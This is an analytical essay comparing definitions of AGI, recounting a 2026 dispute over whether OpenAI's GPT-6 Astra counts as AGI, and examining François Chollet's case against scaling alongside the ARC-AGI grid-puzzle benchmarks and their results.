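In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work largely on their own and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system got its skills or how long that took. The definition is easy to connect to jobs and economic growth, but "most" and "outperform" are vague, and the set of valuable tasks changes as the economy does.

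For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term AGI. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but never made clear what AGI was. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion. From October 2025 an independent panel had to confirm any declaration. In April 2026 the companies replaced the triggers with fixed dates, and Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 whatever OpenAI declares.

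*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of research on test results. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

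| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

Both models scored zero for storing what they learned from recent experience in long-term memory. A simple total can make such a gap look minor. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area and compares different ways of averaging the scores. With a geometric mean, for example, a single zero would reduce GPT-5's overall score from 57% to 0%. The choice of average affects how far away AGI seems, but not whether a system has reached it, because 100% always requires full marks in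 every area.

Chollet had objected to part of this approach in 2019. He argued that people acquire reading and writing through experience, so a test of general intelligence for machines should leave them out and focus on what makes new learning possible. The same objection seems to apply to general knowledge and much of mathematics. Together, reading and writing, general knowledge, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Hendrycks and his colleagues do cover learning, mainly under on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, but it makes up only a fifth of the total.

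In March 2026, DeepMind published a framework, co-written by Legg, that has a different list of ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition. It compares AI systems with ordinary people on each.

### One system under three definitions

Imagine a system that does most paid work better than people do but needs millions of examples to learn each new skill. Its developers have already supplied those examples for several thousand occupations.

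This system would count as AGI under OpenAI's definition, provided it worked with little supervision. It would do badly at jobs that consist largely of dealing with things nobody has seen before, but the definition only requires it to do most work. It would need retraining when software or regulations changed, but it would still qualify if its developers could retrain it quickly enough.

The system would probably fail under the definition by mental abilities. It could get full marks for knowledge, language and mathematics, but the reasoning tests include inferring an unstated rule from a short series of right-or-wrong signals, and the memory tests require remembering something after encountering it once or a few times. If the system got nothing in those two areas and full marks in the other eight, it would score 80%. Hendrycks and his colleagues wouldn't regard this as a contradiction, because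 they say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

Under Chollet's definition, the system would score close to zero. It resembles the slow learner in each occupation, and because the formula averages across occupations, mastering a thousand of them this way would score no higher than mastering one.

If scaling produced this system, OpenAI could say scaling had reached AGI and Chollet could say it had not, while agreeing on everything the system can do. This also explains why Chollet could concede to Patel that automating most jobs might not require AGI.

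### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

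Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. But according to Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, and chief research officer Mark Chen had said it was 80% of the way there.

On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Hours later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes both. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. The missing definition is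 the more serious problem, because the claim can't be checked without one.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that in March Huang described AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a test he left out of his September post. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra could meet this test in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, built such a business.

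Astra also seems to fall short of OpenAI's own definition. Huxiu reports that it can complete tasks of about 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80%. Few employers would say that a worker who fails half of all long assignments outperforms a competent person. Memory would probably still count against Astra under the definition based on mental abilities because, according to Forrester, it loses what it learns during a session when the session ends.

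Huang's best evidence is based on Chollet's definition. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently the model learns new environments, after it matched people on ARC-AGI-3, which tests players on unfamiliar games. But a good result on one kind of test may not carry over to others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that Chollet's approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. It finds the opposite risk in performance-based definitions, which can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

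Marcus's own standard has also drawn criticism. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in the September dispute he relied on a list of ten requirements he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accuses him of shifting the standard from AGI towards superintelligence. The charge is fair for the screenplay, since very few well-educated adults could write one, but much weaker for the video game, which tests learning and which many teenagers would pass.

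Forrester says AGI has arrived, by a definition it published in August 2025, a year before Astra. The definition requires software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Setting the criteria in advance is better practice than declaring success first. But Forrester's first stage, which it thinks Astra barely reaches, covers a system that works in one domain under close supervision, and it's hard to see why that should count as general.

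Chollet's paper suggests that "Has AGI arrived?" is a badly framed question. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, relative to a chosen range of tasks. Anyone claiming that a system has matched humans would have to specify the tasks, the level of skill and the prior knowledge allowed, then compare how much experience the system and humans each need to reach that level. None of the public statements in September came close to meeting these requirements.

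### Does efficiency matter if skill is broad enough?

One objection to Chollet is that a system with enough skills doesn't need to learn efficiently. Every surgeon has to train for years, while a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes. Spread over a million copies, the slow learner's 10 million examples come to ten per copy. The formula would also, oddly, give a score of zero to a system that could already do everything perfectly, because it would have nothing left to learn.

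Chollet accepts this consequence and part of the objection. He says that skill is the right thing to measure if the goal is only to perform a known task, but that it isn't enough when a system has to deal with situations its creators did not plan for. Marcus and two colleagues make a similar point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI was already here. They argue that high benchmark scores are different from flexibility in the real world, which has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

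The examples also have to exist, and nobody has 10 million cases decided under a law that passed last week. The developers could wait for cases to accumulate and then retrain the model, but people would have to do the work in the meantime, and the developers, rather than the model, would have noticed the gap and found a way to fill it. How much this matters depends on how much valuable work is new in Chollet's sense. For routine work, broad skill may well be enough, and inefficient learning only makes training more expensive. Inefficient learning is a much greater handicap in research, which aims to find out what nobody knows yet.

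The zero score for a perfect all-rounder is still hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right. Chollet's formula is most useful as a measure of the ability to learn, which other definitions tend to neglect, and less convincing as an account of everything people mean by intelligence.

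### Do humans get a head start from evolution?

A child who learns a game from ten examples uses a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps pretraining is the machine's equivalent of evolution. If so, it's unfair to count the trillions of tokens used to train a model but ignore the evolution behind the child's brain.

Chollet agrees that people start with priors, and says these are why they learn so well. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that lists four kinds of innate assumption: about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He thinks a fair test should require only these. He also argues that they give people a modest head start, because natural selection adds information to DNA very slowly, and only information that affects survival and stays the same for a long time. Most core knowledge is therefore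 ancient and shared with other primates, and later inventions such as algebra have to be learned.

His reply is weaker on innate ways of learning, such as the tendency to look for causes. He doesn't count these as priors because he considers them part of intelligence itself, but he admits in a footnote that the boundary between the two is subjective. A supporter of scaling can make the same distinction for models, since pretraining may also give them ways of learning, as it seemed to when GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

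The slow learner's score then depends heavily on when one starts counting its experience. If the count begins before training, its E is nearly a million. If it begins afterwards, everything the system learned becomes part of P, which can never exceed 1. Its wasteful training then no longer counts against it on a new task, and its score depends on what it already knows and how quickly it learns the rest. This second method is the one we use for people, since nobody adds evolution's failed experiments to a child's experience. It should apply to pretrained models too, so the size of a training run is not in itself evidence that a model lacks intelligence. The evidence has to come from tasks that are new to both the model and its developers, and those are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public internet.

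## Chollet's argument that larger models alone will not reach AGI

Chollet's case against scaling rests on how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. He has made it since 2017, most fully in chapter 19 of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025). He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to its training data. The network stores patterns and can fill the gaps between them, but it stops changing when training ends. A new situation requires a new procedure, which he argues such a network can't produce. He concludes that making the network larger adds skills without increasing fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

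Chollet defended the argument in June 2024 in Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. According to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he presented it again at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle that August. Metacast has a transcript of the talk. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on his ARC-AGI puzzles, and he changed part of his view.

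### A store that fills the gaps

Chollet thinks deep learning works by interpolation, which means estimating values between known points. Someone who measures 18 degrees at noon and 20 degrees at two o'clock can draw a line between the two points and estimate 19 degrees at one. The line works well between nearby measurements but is useless for guessing the temperature at midnight. In Chollet's view, deep learning does the same thing with a far more complicated curve. That would explain why networks recognise things that resemble their training examples, and also why a network trained on a standard set of photographs mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard.

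On Chollet's account, a language model stores procedures as well as facts. If someone asks it to explain how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate, it retrieves what it has stored about sorting, then applies a stored procedure for changing style. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" makes it retrieve from a nearby place and give a slightly different answer. He thinks this is why rewording a question can change whether a model gets it right. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question in which the weights are equal.

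Developers have since fixed many such failures. Chollet credits the fixes to the more than 25,000 people who, by his count, work full time reviewing models' mistakes and writing better answers. He believes they correct individual questions without fixing the underlying cause. That may well be what happened with the feathers, but it can't explain how later models settled open problems in mathematics, because nobody could have written those answers in advance.

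Patel objected that memorisation can turn into generalisation. His example was grokking, which researchers have observed in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face (9 + 5 = 2). The network first memorises the sums in its training set and fails on all others. With enough further training, it starts to get unseen sums right too. Chollet accepted this and attributed it to compression. The rule for producing the answers is shorter than a list of them, so pressure to simplify pushes the network towards the rule. He also agreed that language models generalise to some degree for the same reason. They have too few parameters to store everything separately, so they build new procedures out of pieces they already have.

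Patel then asked why this process should stop short of fluid intelligence. Chollet replied that a curve can only generalise locally, which was the point in dispute. He is more careful in his textbook, where he concedes that a curve could in principle contain an exact program, just as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. He claims there that for most tasks the curve would be too complicated for training to find. The first premise is therefore a claim about what training achieves in practice, and experiments could overturn it.

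In his AGI-24 talk, Chollet used addition to illustrate degrees of abstraction. At the lowest level, a system stores separate facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4. At the next, it can handle numbers close to those it has seen, with occasional errors. Above that, it has a procedure that adds any two numbers correctly, and an intelligent system can devise such procedures for new problems. Chollet thought the models of 2024 had got past approximate knowledge but had not quite reached exact procedures. He said that fixing their faults would get them to exact procedures, but that devising procedures for new problems would require new ideas.

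### Fixed parameters and learning from a prompt

A language model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, and Chollet concluded that it could learn nothing new at that stage. His best evidence was an ARC-AGI entry by Jack Cole, whose model had only 240 million parameters and scored 35%. Before answering each puzzle, Cole's system briefly trained a copy of the model on that puzzle's examples. Chollet told Patel that without this step the score dropped to 1% or 2%. The system also used other techniques, and the model had already trained on millions of generated puzzles. But the gap suggests that the patterns it had stored were of little use until it could adjust to each new puzzle.

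But models can also learn from their prompts without any change to their parameters. Patel mentioned a test in which Google gave Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into that language. Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its enormous training data and reused it.

This reply is hard to test. A template that can turn any grammar book into working translation is close to what most people would call the ability to learn a language. Patel complained that whenever a model handled something new, Chollet called it interpolation. Chollet answered that if interpolation could handle every kind of novelty, language models would already be AGI. His answer shows only that the models of 2024 had limits, which Patel had never denied.

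Chollet made his point more convincingly by keeping a task simple and changing how familiar it was. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. According to Chollet, language models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. A shift of nine is no harder for anyone who knows the rule. He saw ARC-AGI as the same kind of test, because young children could do many puzzles that defeated models with vastly more knowledge. If models mostly retrieve what they learned in training, their success should depend on how familiar a task is and hardly at all on how complex it is, and in 2024 a good deal of evidence supported that prediction.

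Still, fixed parameters are weaker evidence than Chollet suggested, because they don't by themselves prevent a model from solving a new problem. The model's computation also depends on its prompt and on the text it has written so far, just as a processor can run a new program without any change to its circuits. Because its parameters are fixed, though, the model keeps nothing from a session after it ends, unless other software saves it.

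### When retrieval runs out

Patel asked why developers couldn't train a model on so much data that nothing would be new to it. Chollet said the world changes every day and the number of possible tasks is infinite, so training a model on millions of them covers 0% of the total. Many insects survive with behaviour fixed in their genes because their surroundings are predictable enough. Chollet argued that if ours were too, evolution would have given us fixed behaviour as well. In his AGI-24 talk, he compared skill to a road network, which connects only the places its planners had in mind, and intelligence to a company that can build a road to anywhere.

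The figure of 0% proves little, since people also encounter close to 0% of all possible tasks. How much new tasks differ from old ones matters more. To gauge this, Patel asked when a boss would realise that a newly hired programmer was a language model. "Probably on the first day," Chollet said, because programmers constantly face new problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra could complete 12-hour tasks alone about half the time. Either ordinary work contains less novelty than Chollet thought, which would leave his view of intelligence intact but make it less relevant to jobs, or models can handle more novelty than he thought, which would undermine the view itself.

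Another objection is that a model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited to one fixed series of calculations. A single pass through a network's layers is such a series, much as Chollet describes, but the model runs those layers again for every token and takes in what it has already written. It can repeat a step as often as the problem requires and record exact intermediate results in the text. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet grants that recurrent networks, an older design, have slightly fewer limitations because they apply their calculation in a loop, and a model that reasons in writing also has a loop.

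Patel suggested that some of this might happen inside the network, with the middle layers combining stored procedures into new ones. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet said. But he thought that any model able to do this, however crudely, should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, because their solutions are very short programs. This gave them a test they could both accept, which the models were failing at the time.

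### What a larger store adds

Supporters of scaling point out that larger models do better on benchmarks. Chollet replies that most benchmarks test memory, so a model with a larger memory scores higher. Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the leading models scored about 95%. He argued that a model still has to work out how to combine the fractions in a problem. Chollet said that "reasoning" can mean either picking a stored template and putting in new numbers or building a new procedure out of existing pieces. He thought GSM8K required only templates.

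The company Scale AI tested part of this by writing new questions in the style of GSM8K. According to Patel, some models did much worse on them, but the leading Claude and GPT models did as well as they had on the original questions, so those models had not simply memorised the answers. They could still have memorised the methods, so the result doesn't settle the argument.

Chollet's main evidence for this premise comes from ARC-AGI. He estimates that developers scaled up base models about 50,000 times between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, yet scores on the first version of the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. In the AGI-24 talk, however, he had reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 21%, while most other models scored 5% to 9%. He said that if the score came from a "kernel of reasoning", developers could scale it up and eventually reach general AI, but if it came from memorised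 patterns, they never would. His conclusion in 2024 therefore depended on how these models work, which he had not established.

He also told Patel that a larger store does not raise a system's intelligence "one bit", which is hard to reconcile with another of his answers. When Patel asked why bigger models need fewer examples to learn something, Chollet said they have more reusable building blocks, which help as long as the new material resembles what they already know. Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean learning from fewer examples, so by his own measure scale adds some intelligence, though only for reasonably familiar material.

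### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

Intelligence can help in a new situation only if that situation has something in common with earlier ones. Chollet thinks people can handle new situations because the world is less varied than it looks. His kaleidoscope hypothesis is that experience consists of a fairly small number of elements in ever new combinations, just as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few pieces of coloured glass. For example, someone from the seventeenth century who saw a jet might describe it as a loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings.

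In Chollet's view, intelligence consists of finding the reusable elements in experience, which he calls abstractions, and combining them on the spot into a model of the present situation. He thinks deep learning finds abstractions fairly well, although it needs far more data than people do. But he thinks the classic approach, where a fixed model simply answers, lacks any ability to combine them.

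The hypothesis also gives some support to scaling. If the world has few basic elements, a model trained on most of human writing may already have nearly all of them and only need to learn to combine them. Patel's friends in AI research held roughly this view. They thought it would be fairly straightforward to add deliberate reasoning to large models by using RL to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, and they expected to do so within a couple of years. Chollet's intuition, by contrast, was that the architecture for reasoning was the hard part and "scaling up the interpolative memory is the easy part."

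### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet distinguishes two ways of forming abstractions. Value-centric abstraction groups things by how similar they are. For example, after seeing enough beetles, a person forms a rough picture of each type and matches new beetles to the closest one. This method is fast and approximate but needs many examples, and Chollet considers it the basis of perception and intuition. Program-centric abstraction finds identical structure in things that may look different, as when a software engineer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces both with one general function. This method is slow and exact, and two examples can be enough. Chollet associates it with reasoning and planning.

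People nearly always combine value-centric and program-centric abstraction. For example, a mathematician has a hunch about how a proof should go, then checks each step. Chollet thinks neural networks are very good at value-centric abstraction but have almost no ability to produce the program-centric kind.

Sorting a list of numbers shows the difference. A neural network can learn to sort five numbers from examples of unsorted lists and their sorted versions. Chollet says that this takes a massive amount of data and that the network will still make occasional mistakes. To sort ten numbers, it has to train again from scratch. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders and ten in 3,628,800, so the number of examples that covered the shorter lists well would cover almost none of the longer ones.

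A short program does better. It goes through the list from left to right, compares each number with the next, and swaps them if the first is larger. It repeats this until a pass requires no swaps. Given 3, 1, 2, it swaps 3 and 1 to get 1, 3, 2, then swaps 3 and 2 to get 1, 2, 3. On the next pass it finds nothing to swap and stops. The same program will sort a million numbers without an error.

A neural network can still represent sorting. The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* equals *b* plus the greater of *a* − *b* and zero, and many networks compute this "greater of *x* and zero" in their layers. With the right parameters, such a network could sort five numbers perfectly. But training, which only reduces errors on examples, seldom finds those parameters, and a network built for five inputs cannot accept a sixth.

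A current language model can avoid the problem by writing a sorting program and running it. Chollet does not object to this and told Patel that giving a model a code interpreter was a legitimate way to attack ARC-AGI. But sorting programs are all over the internet, so a model can write one purely by retrieval. For Chollet, it would have to write a program it had never seen.

### Searching for programs

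Chollet proposes pursuing AGI through program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that reproduces the given examples. The search starts from a small set of basic operations. For ARC-AGI, where each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and how they change, these might include mirroring a grid or changing one colour to another. If every example mirrors the grid and turns its blue squares red, no single operation is enough. The software tries each one alone, then tries pairs until "mirror, then turn blue to red" reproduces every example, and applies that program to the test grid.

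| | Deep learning | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A curve with many adjustable parameters | A short program made of basic operations |
| Method | Small changes that reduce the error | Trying combinations until one fits |
| Data needed | Very many examples | A few examples |
| Main obstacle | Too little data | Too many possible programs |

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs but 100 billion billion ten-step programs. Chess players face the same problem and solve it by calculating only the few moves that look promising. Chollet wants neural networks to supply this kind of intuition. If a network could narrow the choice at each step from 100 operations to the best five, the search would have to check fewer than 10 million ten-step programs.

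In the AGI-24 talk, Chollet compared this to planning a metro journey. A passenger can make a quick guess based on distance by drawing a straight line between two stations on the map and seeing which metro lines it crosses. The passenger then checks the exact connections only for routes that use those lines. In his design for AGI, one neural network would suggest the next step of a program, and another might judge whether an unfinished program looked promising or the search should go back. Neural networks would also turn raw images or sounds into the separate objects that programs work with.

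The last part of the design is a shared library. When the system detects that it has written similar code for several tasks, it turns the common part into a general function and saves it for every copy of the system to use, so each problem needs solving only once. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, an account of his June 2025 talk, describes the result as a learner that works like a programmer and reports that his company Ndea is trying to build it. In his textbook, Chollet expects research on learned guidance for program search to grow over the next 10 to 20 years.

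Partial versions of this already worked in 2024. At AGI-24, Chollet described how Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate Python programs for each puzzle and used a separate checker to test them. This scored 42%, the best result on the public leaderboard at the time, although GPT-4o alone solved very few puzzles. Chollet could reasonably take this as support for program search, but it also supports Patel's view, since an ordinary language model wrote the programs and Greenblatt added only a sophisticated prompt, many attempts and a way to test the results.

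Case and Danger's 2026 paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a purely symbolic search program, with no neural network, on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The program scored 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. A combination of this program and the neural system that had won the previous year's contest reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. This is good evidence that the two methods complement each other and that search can be very cheap, but not that search can play the leading role. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview he gave in 2026, AI agents trained with reinforcement learning have since saturated ARC-AGI-2.

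### The remark about OpenAI

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had led the big labs to stop publishing their best research, and because the excitement it created about language models had drawn people and money away from everything else. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

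*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in TechRadar in October 2026. But the remark dates from before o3, and nobody can check how fast the field would have moved without OpenAI. In the AGI-24 talk, Chollet also bet that the next breakthrough would probably come from an outsider while the big labs were busy training bigger models. Four months later, OpenAI used a system built on a language model to produce the result he called a breakthrough, so the approach he had called an off-ramp evidently did contribute to progress. His complaint about secrecy has held up better. When he tried to explain o3, he had to guess how it worked because OpenAI had not published the details.

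### What changed after o3

Chollet told Patel he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. He doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. Six months later, o3 passed that mark at its more expensive setting. In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet wrote that OpenAI's new series had overcome older models' inability to recombine what they had learned.

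Chollet explained the result using his own theory, suggesting that a chain of reasoning is a program in ordinary language that the model both writes and runs. His textbook places o3 in a new era of test-time adaptation, his term for methods that let a system change its behaviour or state to fit a task while working on it. Cole's method, which retrains the model on each puzzle, is one form, and searching through possible solutions is another. Every leading entry in the 2024 ARC Prize contest used test-time adaptation.

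Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, and he saw two differences between it and the system he had proposed. The first was that o3 wrote its programs in English. A computer can run a Python program and check whether it gives the right answer, but another model has to evaluate a program written in English, and that evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. The second was that o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by human experts, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without human examples.

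Both differences have become less important. Models now routinely write code, run it and correct it when it fails. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final solution also lets them learn from their own attempts, without copying an expert's reasoning. Developers have thus built part of Chollet's design by extending language models, which he had not expected. These systems still lack his shared library and a search method built separately from the language model.

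People at the big labs disputed Chollet's account of o3 from the start. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said o3 came from scaling up RL further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also thought each could be a single language model producing text in the usual way. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called the combination of search and current RL methods a dead end.

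If McAleese's description is complete, o3 is a serious problem for the original argument. Its parameters stay fixed while it solves a puzzle, and it is still a curve fitted to data. Chollet can say that the text o3 writes supplies the missing adaptation, and that seems right. But then a system can match the description in his first two premises and still handle new problems, if it can write at length and has learned to use what it writes. Patel's friends were also right about the method and the timing.

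A commenter on the post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* asked how much of Chollet's AGI-24 talk was outdated now that he had acknowledged a breakthrough. The poster replied that the talk was as relevant as ever, provided people also knew about o3. That is true of what Chollet said about base models, but less so of his wider claim that language models had no way to deal with novelty, which he gave up in December.

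### What he still disputes

Chollet's argument remains strong against the claim that pretraining larger base models will be enough. o3 is much better than GPT-4o at ARC-AGI puzzles, but the two share a base model, so the improvement didn't come from a larger store of pretrained patterns. In the abstract for the workshop talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining loss has fallen quickly since then, but lower loss alone doesn't show that base models have become better at unfamiliar problems.

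Chollet's case is much weaker against scaling the whole recipe, which includes RL and test-time compute as well as model size. In the textbook, he says that human-like fluid intelligence will require something beyond current test-time adaptation, and he cites o3's poor results on ARC-AGI-2. Those results were reasonable evidence in early 2025. If RL-trained agents have now saturated the test, as Summify reports, those results no longer show that anything is missing.

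His remaining objection is that scaling is inefficient. He compared o3's performance to "cracking a code with a supercomputer" because it used so much computation on puzzles that people solve easily. Summify's account of the 2026 interview describes program synthesis as a more efficient path to AGI and the present focus on scaling language models as possibly suboptimal. If Summify's wording reflects his position, he is now making a weaker claim than in 2024, when he told Patel that scaling up deep learning would not lead to AGI. An inefficient method can still reach its goal if someone is willing to pay for it. To show that the inefficiency is avoidable, Ndea would have to build a system that learns as broad a range of skills from far less data.

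## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzle tests

The ARC-AGI puzzles test Chollet's prediction that even very large models will fail at easy tasks with unfamiliar rules. The first set, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. ARC Prize released a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Language models failed almost completely at each set when it was new, but by November 2026 the best models solved more than 95% of both.

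### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, a puzzle has at least two example pairs and typically three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which 0 stands for an empty cell:

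```
             Input      Output

Example 1    2 2 0 0    2 2 0 0
             2 0 0 0    2 0 0 0
             0 0 0 3    0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0

Example 2    2 2 0 8    0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
             0 3 3 0    0 3 3 0
             0 3 3 0    0 3 3 0

New grid     0 0 0 2    ?
             8 0 0 2
             8 8 0 0
             8 0 0 5
```

The first example fits several rules, such as keeping the 2s, keeping whatever is in the top left corner, or keeping the largest shape. In the second example, the 2s are in the top left corner and disappear, so only keeping the largest shape fits both examples. The largest shape in the new grid is four 8s, so the answer keeps those and empties every other cell.

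The solver has two attempts to produce the whole grid. Even a grid this small has 10^16 possible answers, so lucky guesses don't raise scores as they do on a multiple-choice exam. The puzzles require only the core knowledge that children usually have before age four, not language or factual knowledge.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and made sure at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve every puzzle without training, though this doesn't show what a typical person would score on the whole test.

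### Keeping the puzzles new

Every puzzle follows a different rule, and ARC Prize keeps many of the puzzles secret. It publishes 400 training puzzles, which teach the format and basic ideas, and some evaluation puzzles for practice. It tests commercial models on a second, semi-private set, which it doesn't publish but which could leak because it has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. It uses a third, fully private set for the final scores in its yearly contest on Kaggle, a data-science platform, where entries run without internet access.

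Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may still have learned the kinds of rule that puzzle writers tend to use.

### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. Years earlier, according to ARC Prize, simple programs that tried one combination of grid operations after another had solved up to 50%. That makes the models' failure more striking, but it also means much of the test could be solved without anything most people would call intelligence.

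In June 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score on the public test puzzles to 50% without changing the model (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt, 2024). He spent about six days on the project, partly on finding better ways to write the grids as text. His prompts included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs that tried to state the rule. Ordinary software then ran the programs on the example pairs and selected those that best reproduced the correct outputs. ARC Prize reported a score of 43% for his method with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

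The method works because software can check each program with little compute, so a rare success is enough. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one correct program in 2,048 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^2048, or about 87%. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 19% with 2,048 programs and 55% with 8,000. If it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. GPT-4o's 5% score therefore understated what it had learned in pretraining, because it could write a correct program for many puzzles, but not reliably enough to do so on the first try.

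OpenAI's o3 did much better that December, scoring 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's token counts imply that a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. It added 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, while o3 cost $26 a puzzle with six samples.

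On 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5% at the two settings. These scores are only a little higher than those on the unpublished puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain much of o3's success. Low-cost methods were also catching up. A large combination of contest entries could now score 81% on the private set, according to ARC Prize. In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the public release of o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

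GPT-4.5, a much larger base model that came out a few months after the o3 test, scored only about 10%, as The Decoder reported.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

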